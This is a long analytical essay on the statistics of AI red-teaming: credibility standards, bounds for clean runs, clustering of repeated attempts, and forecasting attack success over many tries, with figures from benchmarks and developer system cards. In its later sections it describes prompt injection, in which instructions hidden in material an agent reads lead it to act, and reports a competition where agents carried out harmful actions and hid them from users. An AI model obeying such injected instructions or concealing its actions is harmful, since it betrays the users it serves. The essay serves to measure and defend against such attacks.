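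Modellers who need a number therefore have to choose one. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse that replaces older machines with AI-driven robots. The paper starts with the loss distribution for the older machines and adds a small probability of an extreme failure from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts would choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail, then revise both as real failures occurred. This is a reasonable way to explore what might happen, but a full-credibility standard calculated from it would depend more on the experts' guess about the tail than on the test results.

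Losses from AI failures may have heavy tails. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of an AI model that many businesses rely on. Every insured business using the model could have a claim at the same time, so the largest possible loss would grow with the number of users. A red team that runs one agent in one test environment would record that failure once, as a loss to one business. More runs would not add the larger loss to its data.

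### Putting a limit on each loss

Insurers partly remedy this by capping the losses they measure. Lange found that private-car injury insurance needed 3,931 claims for full credibility if he counted only the first $5,000 of each claim, and 5,098 if he counted the first $10,000. A later sample with no limit gave 6,241. A red team could likewise estimate the average harm per run, counting, for example, only the first $1 million of harm from each failure. A capped loss always has a finite variance, so the formula gives a finite standard.

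With a very heavy tail, though, the choice of cap largely determines both the standard and the average loss. Suppose, for illustration, that AI losses followed a Lomax distribution with the index of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber victims. With a cap at 100 times the median loss, the standard would be about 8,900 failures. It would rise to about 37,000 with a cap at 1,000 times the median, and to about 174,000 at 10,000 times. The average capped loss would also roughly double at each step, so readers would need to know the cap to interpret a reported average.

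The harm above the cap still has to be counted, as Mowbray recognised when he excluded coal mining and blasting from his test. Perryman examined a proposal to split each injury claim at $1,000 and set separate rates for the parts below and above. In his example, only 7% of claims exceeded $1,000, but the amounts above $1,000 made up 30% of the total cost. The part below needed about half as much data as undivided claims. The part above needed 702,000 car-years of data, compared with 153,000 for undivided claims, because so few accidents contributed to it.

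Perryman saw two ways for an insurer to collect that much data. It could combine similar territories, which went against the growing preference for local rates, or it could use more years, over which conditions might have changed. A red team could likewise pool its rare severe failures across different models, or across several versions of the same one. It would have more severe failures to study, but a smaller share would come from the system it was about to release.

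## A clean run of 520 prompts

A red team can miss the worst losses because they are too rare to turn up in its sample, and if any harm is that rare, the team may record no failures. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a developer's red team sends each prompt to a new model once, and the judge finds nothing harmful in the responses. A trial here is one prompt with one response, so the team has 520 trials, no failures and an ASR of 0%.

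A run with no failures can't meet the full-credibility standard, and the usual margin of error is no help either. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion, called the Wald interval, comes from the bell curve:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/n).

When the observed rate is zero, the square root in the Wald interval is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% regardless of the number of prompts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which reports many rates close to zero, avoids the Wald interval partly for this reason.

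### The exact bound and the rule of three

If the harm rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts the bound is 0.574%, or about one in 174. A model with a harm rate above that would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run.

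This is the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934. When there are some failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. One failure in 520 would raise the bound to 0.91%. Some authors instead report a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end and has an upper limit of 0.71% for the clean run. Readers comparing published bounds need to check which kind each one is.

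The shortcut comes from taking logarithms. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is close to 3/n. For 520 prompts that gives 0.577%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use this "rule of three" when reporting a series of more than 30 patients with no complications. Drug-safety specialists use it too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can assign side effects that never appeared in a trial a higher frequency than they really have. For example, thirty clean trials give an upper bound of 10%, which is not evidence that the rate is near 10%.

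The bound also doesn't mean that the harm rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.574%. To say that, the team would need a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rates before the test. The choice of prior matters a good deal when the data contain no failures. If the team treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the 95% limit is 0.573%, almost the same as the exact bound. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice when nothing is assumed to be known beforehand, it is about 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) uses this kind of disagreement to argue that analysts with real prior knowledge should include it.

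### Estimating, certifying and comparing

The full-credibility standard is for estimating a rate, which an insurer needs in order to set a price. A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know that the rate is below some limit (certification) or that the new model is safer than the old one (comparison). Estimation, certification and comparison need very different amounts of data.

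If a model's harm rate is 0.1%, estimating it to within 5% of its true value with 90% probability takes about 1.08 million trials. Certifying with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes only 2,995 trials if all of them are clean. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model at 0.1% and one at 0.05%, a team needs about 37,000 prompts per model, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

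*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes 3,679 prompts per model. The figure used here for comparing models extends that calculation. Certifying a 1% limit takes 299 clean prompts, so a benchmark can be large enough to certify one model but much too small to show that another is better.

Certifying that the true rate is below a limit takes far fewer trials than estimating the rate, because it is a much cruder test. After 2,995 clean trials, the true rate could still be 0.09% or one in a billion.

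Good models can also fail a test that allows no failures. A model with a harm rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, will produce at least one failure in 2,995 trials about 26% of the time. If the team instead plans about 4,740 trials and allows one failure, it keeps the same 95% confidence, and this model passes 92% of the time.

The team has to choose the rule before it starts, though. Suppose it plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and only then extends the run to 4,740. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn that any acceptance rule chosen after seeing the responses needs its own error calculation.

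### Mistaking 1,082 failures for 1,082 trials

The actuaries' rule requires 1,082 failures, not 1,082 prompts, so a run of 1,082 prompts with no failures is not fully credible under it. Such a run does put an upper bound of 0.28% on the failure rate.

A team that wanted the failure rate to be below 0.1% would be badly misled. A model with a true rate of 0.1% gets through 1,082 prompts without a failure about 34% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% does so about 11% of the time. If the team needed to certify a limit of only 1%, less than a third as many clean prompts would have been enough.

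### Where the bell curve goes wrong

The bell curve still fits well at 10.8 expected failures, the standard for a tolerance of 50%, so its poor fit at small counts does not explain the zero-width interval.

The bigger fault is in the standard deviation, which the full-credibility formula calculates from the true rate. A team that doesn't know the true rate uses the observed rate instead, as the Wald interval does, and this can be a very poor substitute when the observed count is small. The table separates the two faults, using Poisson counts and a nominal 90% level. The middle column gives the chance that the count lands within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean when the standard deviation is calculated from the true rate. The last column gives the same chance when the standard deviation is calculated from the observed count.

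| Expected failures | Using the true rate | Using the observed count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 90% | 40% |
| 1 | 92% | 63% |
| 3 | 87% | 79% |
| 10.8 | 91% | 89% |

The top row corresponds to 520 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Such a run has no failures 59% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. With 10.8 expected failures, the two methods nearly agree.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the same weakness in ordinary AI benchmarks. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples. Nobody knows the true success rate on a real benchmark, so they simulated benchmarks with known rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of independent right-or-wrong answers at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated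 this simulation of 80,000 benchmarks five times with different random seeds, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

With 100 questions, the nominal 95% bell-curve intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%. They have the same problem as bell-curve intervals with a clean run, because resampling 520 harmless responses can only produce harmless responses.

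For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacement intervals. One is the Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. The other is the Wilson interval, which contains every rate p that is within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed share. It calculates the standard deviation from p rather than from the data, which removes the fault in the last column of the table. For 520 clean prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.73%.

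The 92.5% figure is an average over rates from 0 to 1, so it can hide a much larger shortfall at low rates. Only about one simulated rate in a hundred would have been below 1%. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other ranges and some fixed rates, but none were close to the rates that matter for rare harms. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 100 prompts produce a clean run 90% of the time, so the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate less than 10% of the time.

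Later simulations by Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, support the Wilson interval for tests of 15 to 100 items. The paper recommends it for a single pass-or-fail rate and strongly advises against the bootstrap at these sizes. For comparing two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues favoured a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster.

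Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious because its intervals are usually wider than necessary, but GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) chose it for that caution in *CORE-RL*. They propose a test for customers who buy an AI control system, such as one for a telephone network, without being able to see inside it. The customer runs the system through simulated episodes and accepts it only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below a set limit. For a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure would be enough.

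For 520 clean prompts, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.52% and the exact bound is 0.57%. But a model with a harm rate just above 0.52% has a nearly 7% chance of a clean run, which is more than the 5% error the Wilson bound is supposed to allow. The exact bound's error rate never exceeds 5%, provided the trials are independent. For a release decision, that guarantee seems worth the slightly higher bound.

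### When a clean result is evidence

Kaur approaches the clean run from another direction and calculates how much it should change someone's mind. She sets up two hypotheses: the model has an elevated harm rate p, or it has an acceptable rate, which she usually takes to be half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For a clean run it is

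[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The new odds of an elevated rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a result with a ratio near 1 is very weak evidence.

The ratios below are for 520 prompts. The last two columns give the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds to a tenth or a hundredth.

| Elevated harm rate | Ratio after a clean run | Ratio after one failure | Clean prompts for a tenth | Clean prompts for a hundredth |
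|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 918 | 1,836 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Someone who began with even odds between rates of 1% and 0.5% would, after the clean run, give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate would fall only from 50% to 44%, because a clean run is likely at either rate.

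The column for a single failure shows that one failure in 520 prompts makes an elevated rate of 1% less likely. That rate predicts about five failures and the lower rate predicts between two and three, so one failure fits the lower rate better. The same is true of any elevated rate above about 0.27%. Below that, a failure counts against the model, and below about 0.13% it is stronger evidence against the model than a clean run is for it. At 0.01%, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the elevated rate, while a clean run reduces them by less than 3%.

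One failure can only about double the odds that the rate is elevated, because Kaur's elevated rate is twice the acceptable one and a rare failure is therefore about twice as likely under it. If the acceptable rate were instead a hundredth of an elevated rate of 0.1%, a single failure in 520 prompts would multiply those odds by about 60, while a clean run would still only multiply them by about 0.6. This second pair of hypotheses seems closer to the real question for harms that a developer believes it has almost eliminated, and it makes one confirmed failure very important. Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. One reproducible example nearly settles that question, which no number of clean prompts can do.

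The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Kaur's rule is to release only after the odds of the elevated rate have fallen to a hundredth. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

She assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials. Under that assumption, no clean run can halve the odds once the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. The 100,000 figure is a guess about budgets, and a team that could run a million trials would lower the 0.0014% limit by a factor of ten. That team would still need a million independent prompts, which may be harder to get than the funding.

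Kaur concludes that below the limit developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. For ordinary software, one example is mathematical proof. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone would take about three billion clean runs to certify a failure rate of one in a billion. If a proof covers all but a small share of the possible inputs, testers need to sample only from that share, and the number of runs shrinks in proportion. Nobody has such a proof for most of what a chatbot might be asked.

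### Eight benchmarks

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven are big enough for a clean run to certify a harm rate below 1%, but none can certify a rate below 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of a clean run on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

The suites do worse at comparing models. In 8,000 simulated tests at each setting, she found that AdvBench would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect it 18.7% of the time, and the rate across all eight suites ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%.

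The lowest figure in that range is for XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and the highest is for SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Neither suite measures harmful responses. Kaur acknowledges this and explains that she assumed the same harm rates for every suite, so only the sample sizes are specific to them and the audit shows what tests of these sizes could detect, not the quality of the suites.

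Developers often leave out the numbers needed to repeat such a calculation. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

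All of these calculations assume independent trials, but many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates, which lowers the effective sample size.

Even an independent sample bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Using two measures of text similarity, Kaur found that benchmark prompts resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble real users' requests to chatbots. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because the real requests came mostly from ordinary users and the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. She knew of no large public collection of real attacks that would show how well the benchmarks imitate them.

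### From one clean trial to many attempts

If the harm rate were at the upper bound of 0.574%, an attacker who sent 121 independent prompts would have an even chance of getting at least one harmful response.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk from an AI agent over many attempts also depends on the consequences of an unsuccessful attempt for the agent. They reanalysed a published test of whether two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models could carry out a dangerous four-step task. The testers started each model from a prepared position at the beginning of each step, ten times per step, and neither model ever completed a step. If each attempt at a step counts as a trial, and completing the step counts as a failure in the red-teaming sense, each model had forty trials and no failures.

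Forty clean attempts at the whole task would have given an upper bound of 8.8% on the success rate per attempt, at 97.5% confidence. Splitting the task into its four steps gives a much lower bound. The record is compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% on each of the four steps, but an agent has to complete all of them, and 0.088⁴ is about 0.006%, or one in 16,600.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then asked how many single-step attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The record supports at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps the steps it has completed.

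Both figures rest on assumptions that the forty trials did not test. They require that an agent's chance of completing a step in real use is never higher than it was from the prepared position, whatever has happened before. A hidden factor that helped with every step would break this assumption, and so would learning from earlier attempts. In the worst case, when success on one step guarantees success on all the others, the four rates can't be multiplied to lower the bound, and the bound for the whole task goes back up to 8.8%.

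## Repeated attempts on the same targets

Many safety tests, including the Gemini test, involve repeated attempts on a few targets because repeating a prompt takes far less work than writing a good new one. A red team that makes 100 attempts on each of 159 prompts gets 15,900 results. A trial here is one attempt on one prompt or, in tests of AI agents, on one scenario.

Those 15,900 trials give a much less precise estimate of the harm rate than single trials of 15,900 different prompts would. If 9% of prompts always produced a harmful response and the rest never did, the first attempt on each prompt would show which kind it was, and the other 99 would add no information. If instead every prompt had the same 9% chance of producing a harmful response, repeating a prompt would be as informative as trying a new one. Real prompts fall somewhere between these extremes.

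### Correlation within a prompt

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they call each such group a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, r, is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same cluster. For a red team, the cluster is a prompt. If θ is a prompt's own failure probability and p is the average of θ over all prompts, then

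r = (variance of θ) / [p(1 − p)].

It is 0 when all prompts have the same failure probability and 1 when each prompt always gives the same result.

The effect on the sample comes from adding up variances. In m attempts on one prompt, each result has variance p(1 − p). There are also m(m − 1) ordered pairs of attempts, and each pair adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The number of failures on that prompt therefore has variance

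m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

If the trials were independent, the expression would not include the factor in square brackets. That factor is the design effect, and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. Even a small correlation matters when m is large. If r is 0.01, making 100 attempts per prompt roughly doubles the variance and halves the effective sample size.

By the same measure, Fisher's coal-mine deaths had a design effect of about 29, so a year's 2,291 deaths carried about as much information as 79 independent ones.

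For clustered trials, the full-credibility formula becomes

n ≥ (z/k)² × (1 − p)/p × [1 + (m − 1)r].

### A failure probability for each prompt

To use this formula, a team needs a model of how prompts differ. The beta-binomial model gives each prompt its own failure probability θ, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. It treats attempts on the same prompt as independent once θ is fixed. If the beta distribution has parameters α and β, its mean is α/(α + β) and the intra-cluster correlation is 1/(α + β + 1).

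*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to attacks on chatbots. One of its simulations used 159 prompts with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives a mean failure rate of 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. Few prompts are close to that mean. Half have a rate below about 3.8%, and roughly one in eight is below 0.1%, while one in nine is above 25%.

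With these parameters, r is 1/5.4, or 0.185. With 100 attempts per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.185, or 19.3, so the 15,900 trials have an effective sample size of about 822.

At a 9.1% failure rate, the usual standard (an observed rate within 5% of the true rate, with 90% probability) requires about 10,800 independent trials. A team that counted its 15,900 attempts as independent would think it had easily met the standard. It would expect about 1,445 failures, well above even the familiar 1,082, and would calculate a margin of error of about 4% of the rate. The real margin is about 18%, and the chance of being within 5% of the true rate is about 35%. To meet the standard with 100 attempts per prompt, the team would need about 19,000 failures.

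The 18% margin is for harmful requests in general, assuming the 159 prompts are a random sample of them. For those prompts alone, the margin is only about 3.7%, but attackers don't limit themselves to the benchmark.

Results from attacks on real models can be more clustered than those in the simulation. Feng and colleagues fitted the beta-binomial model to twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge, using 159 prompts from the public benchmark HarmBench. Their fitted parameters imply that r ranges from about 0.06 to 0.63. At 100 attempts per prompt, the 15,900 trials would be equivalent to about 2,400 independent trials in the least clustered case and about 250 in the most clustered. They would meet the standard in nine of the twelve cases if counted as independent, but in none after the correction for clustering.

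### More attempts or more prompts

As the number of attempts per prompt grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by r. For 159 prompts and r = 0.185, the limit is 859. The first 100 attempts on each prompt already reach 822, so further attempts could add only about 37. The table uses the simulation's parameters, and its last two columns show what the standard would require.

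| Attempts per prompt | Effective sample from 159 prompts | Prompts needed for the standard | Total trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | about 10,800 | about 10,800 |
| 5 | 457 | about 3,800 | about 19,000 |
| 10 | 596 | about 2,900 | about 29,000 |
| 100 | 822 | about 2,100 | about 210,000 |
| 1,000 | 855 | about 2,000 | about 2 million |

A red team needs at least about 2,000 prompts, however many times it tries each one. That minimum is (z/k)² × CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the prompts' failure probabilities divided by their mean. Red teams therefore need more prompts when some cause failures far more often than others. Perryman's correction for insurance claims of unequal size has the same form.

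If new prompts were free, the best way to estimate the average rate would be to try each prompt once. They aren't, so some repetition makes sense. When preparing a prompt costs c times as much as making one attempt, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from

m = √[c(1 − r)/r]

attempts per prompt. If c is 100 and r is 0.185, m is about 21. A team using 100 attempts per prompt would be overspending on repetition unless its prompts were very expensive.

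A team also has to repeat at least some prompts to estimate r, because it can't measure how much prompts differ from a single attempt on each. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, with the total fixed at 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise at about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. The split mattered less with the real attacks. For about 8,000 attempts in total, the average forecasting error was 2.15 percentage points with 50 attempts on each of 159 prompts and 2.27 with 200 on each of 40.

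### The chance of at least one failure

An attacker who can try a request 1,000 times needs only one success, so ASR@N is more relevant than the average rate.

A prompt with failure probability θ gets through N attempts without a failure with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of prompts still without a failure, and for large N the result is close to a power law:

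1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N⁻ᵅ, where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent is α because most prompts that survive N attempts have θ below about 1/N, and under a beta distribution the share of prompts with θ that low is roughly proportional to (1/N)ᵅ.

For α = 0.4 and β = 4, C is 1.69. Each time the number of attempts increases tenfold, about 40% of the remaining prompts survive. If all prompts had the same 9.1% rate, almost none would survive 100 attempts.

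| Attempts | ASR@N if every prompt has a 9.1% rate | ASR@N with α = 0.4, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |

ASR@N is also measured per prompt rather than per attempt. Each prompt contributes one yes or no, so the 15,900 attempts provide only 159 results for ASR@100. If the true ASR@100 were 74%, the standard would require about 390 prompts.

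Because α controls how quickly attack success grows with repeated attempts, ranking attacks by their single-attempt success can be misleading. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. For a given ASR@N, a larger α means that the attack will succeed on the remaining prompts sooner. Feng and colleagues describe the opposite effect in one passage, but this follows from their formula.

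They tested the law by forecasting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per prompt. They first made 10,000 attempts on each of the 159 prompts for all twelve combinations, which gave them a nearly exact answer to compare against. Then they drew 100 of those results at random for each prompt, estimated α, and extrapolated with

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵅ.

For example, if 75% of prompts have failed within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.25 × 0.1^0.37, or about 89%.

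Over five random draws, the beta-binomial forecasts missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that treated each prompt's observed rate as its true rate.

The baseline fails because it estimates a failure rate of exactly zero for any prompt with no failures in 100 attempts, and so predicts none in the next 900. But a prompt with a true failure rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no failures in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000. The beta-binomial model avoids this mistake by using results from the other prompts to estimate how many of the apparently safe ones have a low but nonzero failure rate.

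The average error of 1.66 points makes the forecasts look slightly better than they are, because the true ASR@1000 was already above 97% in half of the combinations. Over the other six, the model's errors average 2.5 points, still a large improvement on the baseline's 17.3. The worst forecast was 82.5%, when the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety estimate, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

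A more serious limitation is that the forecasts and the true values came from the same 159 prompts. The test shows that the model can extrapolate to more attempts on those prompts, but it doesn't show whether the results would hold for other prompts. Even a perfect measurement of ASR@1000 on 159 randomly chosen prompts would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the true value were 93%, and nearly 7 points if it were 75%.

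The beta distribution also implies that every prompt will fail eventually. But a filter may block some requests every time, and ASR@N would then level off below 100%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the law that allows for such prompts, but a team would have trouble estimating how many there are, because after 100 clean attempts a prompt that can never fail looks the same as one that fails once in 10,000 tries. When Feng and colleagues checked the basic model, the beta distribution fitted nine of the twelve combinations acceptably. They attributed the three poor fits partly to an excess of prompts that almost never or almost always failed.

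### What developers publish

The Claude 2 result that Kaur found has four flagged prompts out of 328 but no count of harmful responses, which could change the rate per response fivefold. If each flagged prompt produced one harmful response out of five, the rate was 4 in 1,640, or 0.24%. If each produced five, it was 1.2%. In the first case, many prompts may occasionally produce a harmful response, so a persistent attacker would probably find more of them with further attempts. In the second, the results are perfectly clustered by prompt, and further attempts might add nothing. The 1,640 responses could therefore be worth anywhere from 328 to 1,640 independent trials.

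Later system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give more detail, much of it about prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The agent fails if it follows the instruction.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan that allowed 1, 10 or 100 attempts, using attacks already known to work on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If every target had the same 4.7% rate and the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% with 10 attempts and 99% with 100. The lower observed rate at 100 attempts is consistent with clustering, in which attacks succeed quickly on some targets and fail repeatedly on others.

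The beta-binomial model doesn't fit these three figures well, though. A curve that matches the first and last gives only about 27.5% at ten attempts. Perhaps the targets fell into an easy group and a very hard one. The model may also fit poorly because it assumes random repetitions with a fixed chance of success, whereas Gray Swan drew the attempts from a selected pool of attacks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found the same pattern at much higher rates when it tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% success rate and attempts were independent, the average after 25 would be close to 100%. The rates varied widely between tasks, and CAISI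 recommends reporting each task's rate as well as the average. Five tasks are far too few to show what the average would be for other tasks.

For Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 17.8% on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Again, if every scenario had the same single-attempt rate, success would have been almost certain long before the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios Anthropic lists for this kind of test in a later card. If this test also used 14 scenarios, the two figures differ by three scenarios.

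Clustering is easier to see in the later card, for Claude Opus 5, which gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table uses the results with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The fourth column shows the expected number of scenarios with at least one success if every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected at a common rate | Scenarios observed |
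|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | about 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | about 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | about 40 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

Computer use is the most extreme case. The 0.54% is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. A standard estimate of r is only about 0.07, but with 200 attempts per scenario the design effect is about 15. The 15 successes therefore provide about as much information about other scenarios as one independent success would. Readers who saw only the 0.54% and the 2,800 attempts would greatly overestimate how much the test established.

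The coding result is based on more scenarios but is still imprecise. The automated attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, which would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 19% to 49% if the scenarios were a random sample. They were not a random sample of what attackers might try, and the attacker had already trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. If it also adapted to results during the test, a calculation that treats attempts on a scenario as independent would not be enough.

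The share of successful attempts and the share of affected scenarios can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be noise, but a developer that published only one of these figures could make the safeguard look mildly helpful or mildly harmful, depending on which one it chose.

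Clustering also weakens a result with no failures. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 had no failures in the browser test's 129 scenarios, each attempted ten times. Treating these as 1,290 independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 0.23% on the failure rate per attempt. But a run with no failures gives no information about r, so a cautious team would count scenarios instead. That gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios that would fail at least once in ten attempts. The failure rate per attempt can't be higher than that share, so 2.3% is also an upper bound on it, however similar the attempts are.

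The same card, from July 2026, compares models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 selected attacks. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 15-attempt figures would have been about 3% for Opus 5 and 38% for Sol. The shortfall is smaller for Opus 5 partly because 15 attempts at such a low rate rarely produce a second success, so clustering has little effect.

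The tenfold difference between the two models at 15 attempts is large, but it comes from only 28 scenarios, which limits what readers can conclude about other tasks. Two percent of 28 is about half a scenario, so the Opus 5 figure must be an average over different possible sets of attacks rather than a count of failed scenarios, and one or two weak scenarios could account for all of it. Anthropic gives no breakdown by scenario for this benchmark, so readers can't calculate r or an effective sample size. Anthropic also tested the Claude models without added safeguards, whereas the public versions of the other companies' models may have had some.

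Comparisons with later models also need care. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says its prompt-injection results include cases where a safety classifier passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Those results measure two models and a classifier together, unlike the 2.0% for Opus 5, which is for one model alone.

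## Attackers who learn from earlier attempts

When a red team repeats a fixed prompt, the results are correlated, but no result changes the next attempt. A human attacker uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one. In March 2026 Gray Swan published results from a three-week competition in which members of the public competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack AI agents with prompt injection. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

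A trial here is one attempt in one scenario. It counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the harmful action and hides it from the user. The actuaries' rule requires 1,082 failures, and the competition recorded about eight times that many, so by that rule the overall failure rate of 3.2% looks very well measured.

### Counting successes by model

A combined rate for 13 models is of little use to someone choosing one of them. The table compares the most and least vulnerable models with the full-credibility standard, at the usual 5% margin and 90% probability. The last column gives the 90% margin of error, relative to the rate, that would apply if the attempts were independent.

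| | Attempts | Successful attacks | Successes required | Margin if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 272,000 | 8,648 | 1,048 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19,600 | about 1,670 | 990 | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12,000 | about 60 | 1,077 | 21% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro meets the full-credibility standard, but Claude Opus 4.5 falls far short. At its 0.5% attack success rate, Opus would need about 215,000 attempts, nearly four-fifths of all attempts in the competition. The other eleven models had a combined total of about 6,900 successful attacks. Because their success rates are lower than Gemini's, each would need more than the 990 successes required for Gemini, so at most six of them can meet the standard.

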